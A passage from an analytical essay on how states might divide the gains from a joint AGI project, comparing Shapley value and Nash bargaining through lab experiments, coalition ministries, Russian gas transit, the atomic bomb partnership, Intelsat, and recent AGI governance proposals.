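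The monopolist's Shapley share is almost the same as the strong player's in Zurich when a pair could make 90, so the Shapley value can't explain why the results were so different. Lu and Stancsics suggest two other reasons, the first of which is communication. Murnighan and Roth tested six combinations of what players knew and what they could tell each other, and found that the monopolist tended to get less when players could send messages or when everyone learned how the money was divided. Without messages, the monopolist's payoff rose over time. The Zurich students could write whatever they liked, and everyone in the group could read it.

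The second reason is that leaving a player out did not reduce the total to divide in the 1977 game, while in Zurich it reduced the total by at least 10 points. This made it easier for the monopolist in the 1977 game to play the other two off against each other. Because the experiments differ in both respects, it is hard to tell how much each one matters. Communication is probably important, since it also made a difference within the 1977 experiment, but the results over all six conditions, including those with messages, were close to the Shapley value.

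*Large Group Bargaining in a Characteristic Function Game* extends the comparison to groups of seven to twelve players, including one monopolist. The monopolist was again very powerful, especially when the players couldn't communicate, and its payoff grew over seven trials.

These results suggest that the format of AGI talks could affect the shares. A follower that Leader could easily replace would do better in an open conference, where the followers could compare offers and appeal to fairness. Leader would do better in separate, confidential talks with each follower. Governments can send private messages, which the Zurich students could not do, so the Zurich averages may understate what a strong state would get.

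### Equal shares or equal gains?

The Zurich students may have chosen equal splits because they were following something like Nash bargaining, or because they liked equal shares. Both lead to the same split when solo payoffs are zero. If one party would get more than the other without a deal, Nash bargaining equalises their gains from the deal, while an equal split equalises their totals.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested Nash bargaining with pairs of players whose disagreement payoffs varied at random. Under Nash bargaining, a player's share should rise by 5 when their own disagreement payoff rises by 10, and fall by 5 when the other player's does. The actual changes were about half as large. Experience and moderately higher stakes made little difference. Risk aversion couldn't explain the weak response,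 but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could.

The follow-up, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), made players earn their disagreement payoffs, the amounts they would get without a deal. Players spent five minutes turning letters into numbers, and each word they finished added 15 pence to their payoff. They then bargained over £10. In about a quarter of the pairs, one player had earned more than £5, so an equal split would have left that player worse off than with no deal. For the pairs that reached agreement, the table shows the size of the response to disagreement payoffs as a percentage of what Nash bargaining predicts.

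| | One demand each, made at the same time | Two minutes of offers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither player could get more than half without a deal | 25% | 68% |
| One player could get more than half without a deal | 72% | 87% |

Players were most drawn to an equal split when they had to guess each other's demands, because it was the easiest guess to make. This tendency mostly disappeared when one player could get more than half without a deal. When players had two minutes to exchange offers, exact equal splits made up only 8% of agreements in those pairs, compared with 42% in the other pairs. The 87% response in the bottom row is also statistically consistent with a full response.

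Treaty talks resemble two minutes of offers more than a single guess. If the same percentages applied to a deal between Leader and Rival alone, Leader would get 38.4 out of 70 when the gap is narrow, compared with a Nash share of 40. When the gap is wide, it would get 78.3 out of 100, compared with 82.5. A response of only 50% would give it 66.3 in the wide case, which it would refuse because its own program is worth 70. A leader that can make more than half of the total alone would also refuse an equal split of the total, so an equal split of the surplus becomes the obvious compromise. Nash bargaining may therefore predict deals between two states better when the gap is wide, even though a wide gap makes their totals less equal.

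Social pressure can be stronger than these results suggest. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which people bargained face to face and signed a joint record of the result. Many agreed to equal splits, even though one side could have had around 80% without an agreement. In a later experiment, people used a strong position mainly when they felt they had earned it and the instructions made clear that using it was acceptable. Even then, the favoured players averaged less than they could have had without a deal. Governments normally instruct their diplomats to get the best terms they can, so diplomats should find it easier to press an advantage than these volunteers did.

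### Waiting or leaving

When a party has to leave the talks to use its alternative, as in *An Outside Option Experiment*, the alternative tends to affect the deal only if the party would otherwise leave to take it. Game theorists call this rule "deal-me-out", and use "split-the-difference" for the rule that treats the alternative as a disagreement payoff.

In *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016) tested both rules on agreements that nobody enforces. They assumed that people are honest but find it hard to resist a temptation to break their word. A version of deal-me-out that allows for those temptations clearly predicted best. A treaty on AGI would also depend on parties keeping promises that no court could enforce.

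If deal-me-out applied everywhere, Anbarci and Feltovich's players would have ignored disagreement payoffs below half of the total. Instead, when they had time to exchange offers, they made about two-thirds of the predicted adjustment. But these players received their disagreement payoffs automatically if time ran out, without having to leave. The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible, and they support the distinction between a program that produces benefits during the talks and one that produces them only after a state has left.

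### What outsiders consider fair

Bargainers' choices mix their sense of fairness with their self-interest. To isolate fairness, de Clippel and Rozen asked people to divide money among three others, with no effect on their own pay (*Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, 2019). In one version, three musicians earn $900 as a trio. The first and second could earn $800 as a duo, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400. None could perform alone.

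The Nash division here is an equal split, which gives each musician $300. The Shapley value gives them $400, $300 and $200. The average answer was $374, $296 and $231, which falls between the two divisions.

Across all the cases tested, a weighted average of the equal split and the Shapley value described the average answers very well. The weight on the Shapley value was 61% for the musicians. It was 37% when the recipients held items that gave each group its value, whether they had earned the items by answering quiz questions or got them by chance. The setting therefore affected people's answers more than whether the recipients had done anything to deserve the money, though the observers in the quiz version knew little about how hard the quiz was.

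In one case with the same structure as Murnighan and Roth's game, observers gave the monopolist between 44% and 54% of the total, on average. The monopolist in Murnighan and Roth's game got close to its Shapley share of 67%, so competition between the weaker players seems to have given it more than outsiders would have thought fair. In another case, observers gave 16 to 22% to a recipient who added nothing to any group. The member who added nothing in Zurich got about the same share, which suggests that the other two were being generous.

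None of these recipients could produce anything alone, unlike states with their own AGI programs. In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, d'Eon and Larson (2020) filled this gap by asking online workers to divide 60 pieces of gold among three people playing a video game. In three of the cases, the Shapley shares are the same but the solo payoffs differ. The Nash shares in this table are calculated from those solo payoffs.

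| Solo payoffs | Shapley shares | Nash shares |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40, 10, 10 | 30, 15, 15 | 40, 10, 10 |
| 15, 0, 0 | 30, 15, 15 | 30, 15, 15 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 30, 15, 15 | 20, 20, 20 |

At least a third of the 75 workers chose an equal split in every case. Overall, their answers, like the Nash shares, were most unequal in the top row and least unequal in the bottom row. In the top row, 14 workers chose a split close to 40, 10 and 10, compared with 3 in the middle row. In some cases in a second experiment, two players had the same Shapley share but different solo payoffs. Most people who departed from an equal split in those cases favoured the player who could make more alone.

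Nash bargaining predicts the direction of these answers well, but few people applied any formula consistently. D'Eon and Larson tried a broad family of formulas that includes the equal split, the Shapley division and the Nash division. Only about 40% of participants fit any of these formulas, even loosely, and most of those chose an equal split every time.

If voters and other governments judge an AGI deal in the same way, they may readily accept that a state with a strong program deserves more. They may be slower to see why a state like Supplier does, because it has no program and its contribution can be seen only in the value of the groups it joins.

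### Ministries in proportion to seats

Political parties that form a coalition government also divide something valuable, and their experienced negotiators do it repeatedly. In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that coalition members expect rewards in proportion to the resources they bring. This pattern, known as Gamson's law, closely fits the division of ministries in postwar western Europe. A party's share of the ministries is usually near its share of the coalition's seats, although small parties often get slightly more.

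Neither bargaining rule predicts that governing parties will divide ministries in proportion to their seats. Suppose three parties have 45, 45 and 10 seats in a parliament of 100. Any two of them have a majority, so the small party is as useful a partner as a large one. If it governed with one of the large parties, both Nash bargaining and the Shapley value would give each party half the ministries. Dividing ministries by seats would give the small party 18%.

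Political scientists disagree about why the pattern holds. Parties with more seats also tend to have more bargaining power, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains it. Some researchers measure a party's power by how often its votes are needed for a majority, and find that the party that forms the government gets a bonus, as many bargaining models predict. Others think that counting seats is a convention that saves parties from having the same argument after every election.

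Dividing gains in proportion to a visible contribution is a serious alternative to both rules. For AGI, the nearest equivalent would be to count the chips or money each partner contributes, whether or not Leader could replace one partner with another. States may find it harder to agree on such a convention than political parties, which can count seats, because nobody has settled how many chips equal a year of work by the best researchers.

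### Russian gas and the countries in between

International pipelines offer a closer parallel. Around 2001, Russia's pipelines to western Europe ran through Ukraine and Belarus, so it had to share the profit from its gas exports with them. Hubert and Ikonnikova (2009), in *Investment Options and Bargaining Power the Eurasian Supply Chain for Natural Gas*, used the costs of existing and possible pipelines to estimate how much profit each group of countries could make. They then calculated how the Shapley value would divide the total profit among Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Poland, Slovakia, Latvia and Lithuania.

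| Assumption about new pipelines | Russia | Ukraine | Belarus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody can build any | 57.1% | 31.8% | 11.1% |
| Countries can build them after four years | 74.5% | 16.8% | 6.5% |
| Countries can build them at once | 82.4% | 10.1% | 4.3% |

The existing pipelines were enough for all seven countries together, so the best joint plan was to build nothing new. Russia still gained from being able to build pipelines, even if it never did. A pipeline under the Baltic Sea, bypassing every transit country, was both the most valuable option and the most expensive. Using only that pipeline, Russia could make 57% of the full profit by itself. Similarly, a front-runner that could eventually make its own chips might get better terms from a supplier long before it opened a factory.

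Hubert and Ikonnikova compared their results with the transit fees and gas prices that Russia agreed with Ukraine and Belarus in 2001 and 2002. The Shapley shares with a delay, in the middle row, predicted the two countries' shares surprisingly well. The nucleolus, a rule that always picks a division in the core if one exists, predicted too little for both. In this model, the nucleolus gives each transit country half of what that country adds by joining last, about 10% for Ukraine and 3% for Belarus.

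They didn't test Nash bargaining, but it would probably have done worse. With equal weights, it would give Ukraine and Belarus the same share, because neither could sell any Russian gas alone. Yet Ukraine's pipelines could carry two and a half times as much as the one through Belarus. If all seven countries bargained together, Latvia would also get as much as Ukraine, even though it had no part in the existing route.

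This is some of the best evidence that the Shapley value can describe a bargain between states, but it is only one case. Hubert and Ikonnikova call the evidence "somewhat speculative" because, to measure the actual shares, they had to assume what Ukraine and Belarus would have paid for their own gas if Russia had exported none to western Europe. The predictions also depend heavily on how long new pipelines would take to build and how much countries discount the future. Ukraine's predicted share ranges from 10% to 32%, which makes it easier to find a version of the model that fits the actual share.

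The terms didn't last either. Russia and Ukraine set up a joint company in 2004 to handle Ukraine's gas imports, but Ukraine never handed over its pipelines, and the arrangement collapsed after a change of government. Russia cut supplies in January 2006 when the two countries couldn't agree on a price. In January 2009 another dispute stopped gas flowing along the main route to Europe for two weeks. Even if a rule correctly describes how states divide the gains in one year, it may not help much in predicting whether they will keep to that division.

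A Russian export pipeline also crossed Poland, but contracts and constitutional protections kept Poland from blocking the gas, and in 2007 Polish courts stopped a transit fee increase of just 2%. Hubert and Ikonnikova therefore treated Poland as having no power over the existing pipeline. States in an AGI project could likewise reduce a member's power to hold up the others by placing shared data centres where courts would protect their access.

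### From students to governments

The sums in these experiments were tiny. In Zurich, a strong player who accepted an equal split gave up at most 3.60 francs a round compared with the Shapley value. Anbarci and Feltovich found that moderately higher stakes made little difference, but we can't infer much from that about a project worth trillions of dollars. A government that gave up 30% of such a project for the sake of equality would have to justify the decision to its voters or its army.

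Governments also have more time. In five minutes, people can agree on thirds but can hardly explore every alternative, and the monopolists in the 1970s experiments often did better with practice. Over months of talks, a front-runner could repeatedly compare offers from its possible partners. For these reasons, states would probably be less inclined than students to settle on equal totals.

Uncertainty, however, favors a simple formula. The students knew exactly what every group could make, while governments would have to guess. When nobody can show that a partner is worth 20 instead of 10, a simple formula is easier to defend. Party leaders also follow a simple formula when they form coalition governments, where the stakes are high, so the habit doesn't seem limited to inexperienced bargainers. But their formula gives more to parties that contribute more, so it offers little support for equal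 shares among states that contribute very different amounts.

People also refuse offers they find insulting. Lu and Stancsics note that when one person proposes a division and another can only accept it or leave both with nothing, people often reject offers of less than 20%. Some of the weak players in Zurich also turned down small offers, however poor their position was. When the gap is wide, the Shapley value gives Rival 8.3, which is 3.3 more than it could make alone but only 13% of the surplus. Nash bargaining gives it a third of the surplus. A government that judged the offer by its share of the surplus might reject the Shapley division out of pride, even though it would lose by refusing. This would hurt Leader and Supplier less than a refusal hurts the proposer in the experiments, because they would get 91.7 with Rival and could still make 90 without it.

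## How have joint projects and AGI proposals set shares?

States that have shared a technology do not seem to have used either the Shapley value or Nash bargaining. They have set shares by how much each member paid or used, or by what the strongest member would accept, though the results can still resemble one rule more than the other. The British-American partnership on the atomic bomb is the closer precedent for AGI's military importance, and Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, is the closer one for its commercial uses. One recent AGI proposal borrows heavily from Intelsat.

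### Britain's atomic lead

In the summer of 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. A committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and its findings helped persuade the US government to take the idea seriously. That October President Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. The British reply was slow and unenthusiastic, partly because officials doubted American security and wanted to keep control of their own project.

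Within a year the Americans had put far more money and industrial capacity into the work than Britain could spare in wartime. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was losing its value. He advised merging the two projects while Britain still had something to offer. By early 1943 the Americans were sharply restricting what they told the British.

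The Shapley value and Nash bargaining always agree for two parties, so this case cannot favour one over the other. It does show how quickly a share can shrink under both. As an invented example, suppose the joint project was worth 100 throughout. If Britain's own program was worth 25 in 1941 and America's was worth 20, Britain's share would have been 52.5. If those values had changed to 5 and 80 by 1943, Britain's share would have fallen to 12.5.

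Neither the Shapley value nor Nash bargaining compensates a party for past work. Once the British had handed over their results, the United States could do more alone, so both rules would credit those results to the United States.

Roosevelt and Churchill set the terms of their countries' joint atomic bomb project in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each country needed the other's consent to use the bomb against a third party or share information with one. Britain accepted whatever division of postwar industrial and commercial benefits the President considered fair, because the United States was carrying a heavy burden of production. This justification appealed to contribution, but the agreement set no shares and left the larger contributor to choose them later.

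*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes Britain and Canada as mainly handing research and some scientists to an American project, with no part in its decisions. Britain did have a formal say, because the bomb's use required its consent, which it gave in July 1945, but this requirement gave it little control in practice.

In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended almost all exchange of information with Britain. Most members did not know about the Quebec Agreement, because the two governments had kept it secret. Britain had run into the commitment problem, because the United States no longer needed its help and nothing made the earlier promises binding.

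Britain regained some leverage through uranium. Britain and the United States had been buying ore together, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and after the war they divided it about equally, although Britain could not yet use much of its half. In January 1948 Britain let the United States have all the Congo's output for two years, along with part of the British stockpile, and gave up its right of consent. In return it got a limited exchange of technical information. This was poor compared with what Roosevelt had offered in 1941, but more than Britain could still have obtained with its research. A partner needs an idea only once but needs ore every year, so in an AGI project, a state that supplies chips would probably keep its bargaining power longer than one that supplies research.

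### Satellites and telephone calls

Intelsat began in August 1964 with interim terms, which appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member had a quota, which set its share of the costs, of the ownership of the satellites and of the votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Vatican City 0.05%. The costs were initially estimated at $200 million.

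Intelsat's quotas came from estimates of international telephone traffic, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which raised the American quota because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought gives that quota as 60.1%, but the treaty lists 61.0%. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% in total, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion to make room. A 61.0% quota could therefore fall no lower than 50.6%, whereas a 60.1% quota could have fallen to 49.9%, leaving the United States without a majority.

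Dividing a telephone network by traffic can give exactly the Shapley value. Suppose calls between the United States and Britain are worth 60, calls between the United States and France 30, and calls between Britain and France 10. A country alone produces nothing, and a pair produces only the value of the calls between them. The Shapley value splits each of these amounts equally between the two ends, which gives the United States 45, Britain 35 and France 20. If each call counts once at each end, these are also the three countries' percentages of the traffic. Nash bargaining would give each country a third.

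The match is less exact when the calculation includes who could launch the satellites. If only the United States could, Britain and France could produce nothing without it, and calls between them would depend on all three countries. The Shapley shares would then be 48.3, 33.3 and 18.3 percent. Quotas based on traffic gave the United States nothing extra for its technology. The treaty also left most of the cost of developing rockets out of the shared costs, so the United States earned no quota for that spending either.

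The United States could probably have demanded more. It had the technology to build a satellite system alone, and Comsat, the company it had created for the purpose, had raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that their technology was not good enough. If the terms had depended only on what each side could do without a deal, the Europeans would have had very little to bargain with.

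Forethought's explanation is that the United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and a system imposed on other countries would not have provided one. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them. The allies therefore contributed consent and legitimacy, which a count of telephone calls does not measure. Equal-weight Nash bargaining still fits the quotas badly, because it would have given Vatican City the same share of the surplus as Britain, whose quota was 168 times Vatican City's.

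Quotas also divided only part of the gains. Members earned a return on their investment, but much of the benefit went to whoever used the satellites, so a country with a tiny quota could still gain a lot from reliable telephone calls. Members also got free use of inventions from the jointly funded work, and the managers tried to spread contracts roughly in line with quotas when bids were equally good.

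### From 61% of the votes to 40%

Ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. For 14 kinds of important decision, such as the choice of satellite, it needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if there was still no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5% at the start, so the United States could then have gone ahead with their support and no European votes. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

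The permanent terms took effect in 1973. The text in the United Nations treaty series ties each member's investment to its actual percentage of use, with no upper limit. However, no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was split equally among the other governors. If the largest member's use entitled it to 52% of the votes on a board of 21, each of the other 20 governors would gain 0.6 percentage points, whether it started with 1% or 10%. The excess votes were thus divided as in Nash bargaining, while profits were still divided according to use.

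The Shapley value can also measure control. In 1954, Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power in which members join a group one at a time. A member's power is the proportion of possible joining orders in which its vote turns a losing group into a winning one. The table applies this measure to Intelsat and to Forethought's AGI plan, described below. For simplicity, it assumes that 20 equal partners hold the remaining votes.

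| Decisions | Votes of the largest member | Its voting power |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intelsat from 1964, ordinary | 61% | 100% |
| Intelsat from 1964, important | 61% | 66.7% |
| Intelsat from 1973, substantive | 40% | 42.9% |
| Forethought's plan, ordinary | 52% | 100% |
| Forethought's plan, major (counting votes only) | 52% | 66.7% |

Under the 1973 rules, a substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors. A member with 40% of the votes could prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed three other governors on its side to block the decision.

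Surprisingly, the United States agreed to this. The interim terms were to stay in force until new ones replaced them, which required approval from members holding two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half, so it could have blocked any replacement. If the interim terms had been its disagreement payoff, neither the Shapley value nor Nash bargaining would have left it worse off than those terms did.

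However, the United States' partners could withdraw on three months' notice, so it could not be sure of keeping the interim system as it was. Forethought also notes that Washington had expected from the start to accept less favourable permanent terms in exchange for a quick first agreement. It also wanted to keep a ban on separate regional systems, but had to accept a procedure for setting them up. The United States may have given up votes it rarely needed in order to keep the other members in a system it valued. A state that controlled AGI might not value its partners' membership as highly.

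### Fifty-two percent for the United States

Forethought bases its 2026 plan for a joint AGI project on Intelsat. The United States would hold 52% of the equity. The other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which mainly means that they do not attack members and do not train frontier models without permission. Other states, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. No government or AI company seems to have published comparable percentages for a joint AGI project.

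Forethought justifies the American share by the disagreement payoff. It argues that the United States already dominates AI and would probably dominate AGI too without an international project. The founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so the plan looks like payment by contribution, but bargaining power determines the equity, which in turn determines how much each founder invests.

The 52% figure does not come from either formula. Suppose the nine founders divided 100 by Nash bargaining, with equal weights, and only the United States could produce anything alone. An American share of 52 would imply that the United States could produce 46 alone, and each of the others would get 6, or 48 in total. Forethought gives those eight only 15% because it sets aside a third of the equity for countries and investors outside the founding group. If the eight bargained as one party, an American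 share of 52 would imply that the United States could produce just 4 alone. The same 52% can therefore be more or less than Nash bargaining would give the United States, depending on whether the other eight bargain separately or together.

Equity also differs from a share of the gains because members have to pay for it. Suppose the project costs 20 and earns 120, so it is worth 100 after costs, as in the running example. If buyers pay only their part of the costs and countries in good standing pay nothing, the United States would gain 50.8, the other founders 14.7, the buyers 22.5 and the countries in good standing 12. Those countries get more than a tenth of the gains from their free tenth of the equity because they bear none of the costs.

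Half of that tenth would be divided equally among countries and half by population. With 190 countries in good standing, a country with a sixth of their combined population would get about 0.86% of the equity, or about 1 of the 120 that the project earned in the running example. That is more than Supplier could make alone, but Rival's program was worth 20 when the gap was narrow and 5 when it was wide. A large state with a serious AGI program would not give it up for 1. It would need to buy more equity or to fear the plan's penalty, which excludes countries not in good standing from all AI-related trade. Forethought's plan encourages China to join as an ordinary member, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

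Control could be more concentrated than equity, because companies and individuals who bought shares would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States' 52% stake would make up 67.5% of the voting shares. The plan, as Forethought summarizes it, would still require two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but its draft treaty mentions only two-thirds of the votes. Under that wording, the United States could make even major decisions alone if non-voting shares were excluded from the total.

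### What the allies could offer or threaten

Forethought lists five "carrots" and five "sticks" that might persuade the United States to join. These cannot be cleanly sorted into contributions and threats, and the Shapley value and Nash bargaining reward them differently.

| What allies could do | What it would change | Effect on the allies' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Share costs, supply researchers, guarantee chip deliveries | What groups that include them can produce | Higher under both rules, usually more so under the Shapley value |
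| Withhold chips, keep their citizens from working on American projects, close their markets | What the United States could do alone | Higher under both rules |
| Supply China instead | What a supplier and China could do together | Higher under the Shapley value |
| Build their own AGI program together | What the allies could do without the United States | Higher under the Shapley value, or under Nash bargaining if they act as one party |
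| Attack American data centres | The damage if talks fail | Higher only under versions that count threats |

The second row assumes that the United States could otherwise count on those inputs and markets. The third assumes that China is a player and leaves out any harm a stronger China would do to the others.

Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but argues that they would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close and that missing out could leave them powerless. It also thinks the threats need not be very credible, because the plan requires only a small concession from a country that would keep most of the control. That seems right, but a weak threat would not win the allies 48% of the gains.

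The offers that mattered would depend on what American leaders expected from AI. If they thought it would be about as important as electricity or the internet, cost-sharing would be one of the stronger arguments. If they expected a sudden leap to superintelligence, they would spend almost any amount to get a lead, and supply chains and threats would matter more. Forethought considers the first scenario more likely, although the second would make a joint project easier to create.

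### Shares for sale

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the company or companies that build AGI. In one version, a single American company would lead, and foreign governments, including rivals, could invest up to a limit, such as 20% for any one country. Different classes of share could carry different numbers of votes, and those with more might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI.

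Shares would go to whoever paid for them, so this is a division by financial contribution. But a buyer's gain depends on the price as well as the percentage. In the example of the project that costs 20 and earns 120, a state that bought a fifth at cost, as Intelsat's members did, would pay 4 and receive 24. If it bought the same shares on a stock market that expected earnings of 120, it would pay about 24 and on average gain nothing, because the existing owners would already have taken the surplus. Buyers would profit only if the market had underestimated AGI or if they bought early.

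Even at full price, the shares could serve as insurance, because a country whose workers lost income to AGI would receive dividends from the companies that had replaced them. Cross-holdings could also make a race less intense. If the winning company earned 100 and the losing company nothing, and each side owned 20% of the other's company, the winner would get 80 and the loser 20. The gap between winning and losing would shrink from 100 to 60.

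Bostrom concedes that poor countries would have little influence per person, and asks what the realistic alternatives are. He compares the plan with a national American project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. The coefficient for ownership of the world's shares is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in AGI and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96. The comparison supports open investment over a purely American project, but it is a weak test, since a project that gave every country even a small free stake could easily do better. Bostrom replies that the powerful would be less likely to accept such a project.

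### A partnership without percentages

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, but sets no shares. It bases the partnership on the F-35 fighter program, which put partner countries in three tiers. The tiers reflected how much each country paid, how much technology it received, whether it could bid for contracts and when it would get its aircraft. An AGI project could likewise give larger contributors earlier or fuller access to its models.

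Tiers reward contribution more crudely than the Shapley value does, but they are easier to agree on because nobody has to estimate what the project would be worth without, say, Canada. However, money paid in is easier to see than an irreplaceable input, so a small country with a vital supplier might be put in the bottom tier for paying little when its Shapley value would place it in the top one.

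The allies' bargaining power would come from the AGI project they could start without the United States. They could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. The European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which might form the core of the project.

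According to the paper, this alternative is probably not fully credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, which Washington could threaten to withdraw. Their disagreement payoffs therefore include defence as well as AI, and a negotiator who looked only at chips would overestimate their bargaining position. The paper predicts that the United States would make the final decisions after consulting its partners, and would take the largest benefits. The partners could complain or leave. This arrangement is uncomfortably close to the Quebec Agreement, in which the stronger partner decided what was fair.

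### Payments for need and restraint

Many countries would bring neither money nor chips to a project. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and colleagues consider several reasons to pay them anyway. One is need, because AI could reduce poverty or replace the jobs poorer countries depend on. Neither the Shapley value nor Nash bargaining takes need into account, so a payment based on need requires a separate decision about fairness.

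Payments for restraint fit the theory better. A leading state could offer part of its gains to countries that agree not to race or that meet safety standards. The offer must be worth more to them than racing. In the earlier example of a winner-take-all race, Rival's chance of winning was worth 4.5 when it was far behind and 27 when it was closer. A fixed payment of 10 would be enough in the first case and far too little in the second. Rival would also have to lose the payment if it started racing again.

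The effects of sharing also depend on whether the leader gives technology or cash. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology makes a race more intense, because it brings the laggard close enough to have a chance of winning. The laggard also keeps the technology after the agreement ends. If a gift of AI models raised Rival's solo payoff from 5 to 15 in the three-state example, its Nash share in later talks would rise by 6.7. An annual cash payment would raise that share less, unless Rival spent the money on chips.

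Companies could make a similar promise through a "windfall clause", a commitment to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. They would sign it before they knew whether they would ever reach the threshold, when they expect to give up little. Such promises are hard to keep. OpenAI began by capping investors' returns and assigning anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment. Governments have a mixed record too. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. Dennis and colleagues also discuss a public fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay dividends internationally. Such a fund would be harder to cancel than an annual aid budget because it would already own the shares.

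### If the gap widens after signing

Suppose that states sign when the gap is narrow, and that the value of Leader's own program would later rise from 30 to 70. Leader's gain of 50.8 under Forethought's plan would at first exceed what it could make alone, but would later fall well short of it. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, which should slow the growth of Leader's solo payoff. That payoff could still grow, though, because Leader's companies would do much of the project's work and their engineers would retain what they learned.

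The plan therefore includes physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Even imperfect safeguards could keep Leader in the project. If Leader could get 70 by taking over the project but nothing if the safeguards worked, it would do better to stay as long as they had more than about a 27% chance of working. The safeguards would be much weaker if Leader's engineers knew enough to rebuild the models in a few months.

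Forethought's plan would also replace its interim terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. When Intelsat's members replaced their interim terms, the leading country's share of the votes fell. With AGI, the leader's share might rise instead, because a country with AGI might need its partners less each year, whereas Intelsat still needed foreign ground stations in 1973. Forethought's draft doesn't say what happens if the deadline passes without new terms. Countries that are behind should want it to specify that the old terms continue until new ones take effect, as Intelsat's interim agreement did.

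Under Intelsat's permanent terms, a member's investment share rose with its use of the system, but its votes were capped at 40%. An AGI project could similarly let the leader's income grow with its contribution, giving it less reason to leave, while capping its voting power. This would suit partners that worry more about domination than about money.

Under Bostrom's open investment proposal, a widening gap would not by itself change anyone's percentage. A laggard that owned 20% of the leading company would still own 20%, and would profit from the lead. It could lose badly if it bet on the wrong company, so it would be wise to buy shares in several. The greater danger is that the host government would seize the company or tax away its profits once it saw how much they were worth. To guard against this, Bostrom suggests treaties, public pledges, and placing some data centres in other countries,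 which could seize them in retaliation. He also hopes that powerful American shareholders would defend everyone's property rights to protect their own. That protection would be weakest if the government saw AGI as a matter of national survival.

The partnership modelled on the F-35 would leave allies the most exposed. They would have no fixed shares, the data centres would be in the United States, and their threat to leave would weaken as the United States learned to replace them. Their best protection would be to contribute gradually. In the proposal, the project would begin with a pilot and then buy chips one generation at a time, so suppliers could ask for better terms before each new order. They would lose some of this leverage if they promised early to sell their best chips only to the project. Holding a working copy of the models could also protect allies, since they could lose access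 through American servers overnight, though the copy would soon be out of date.
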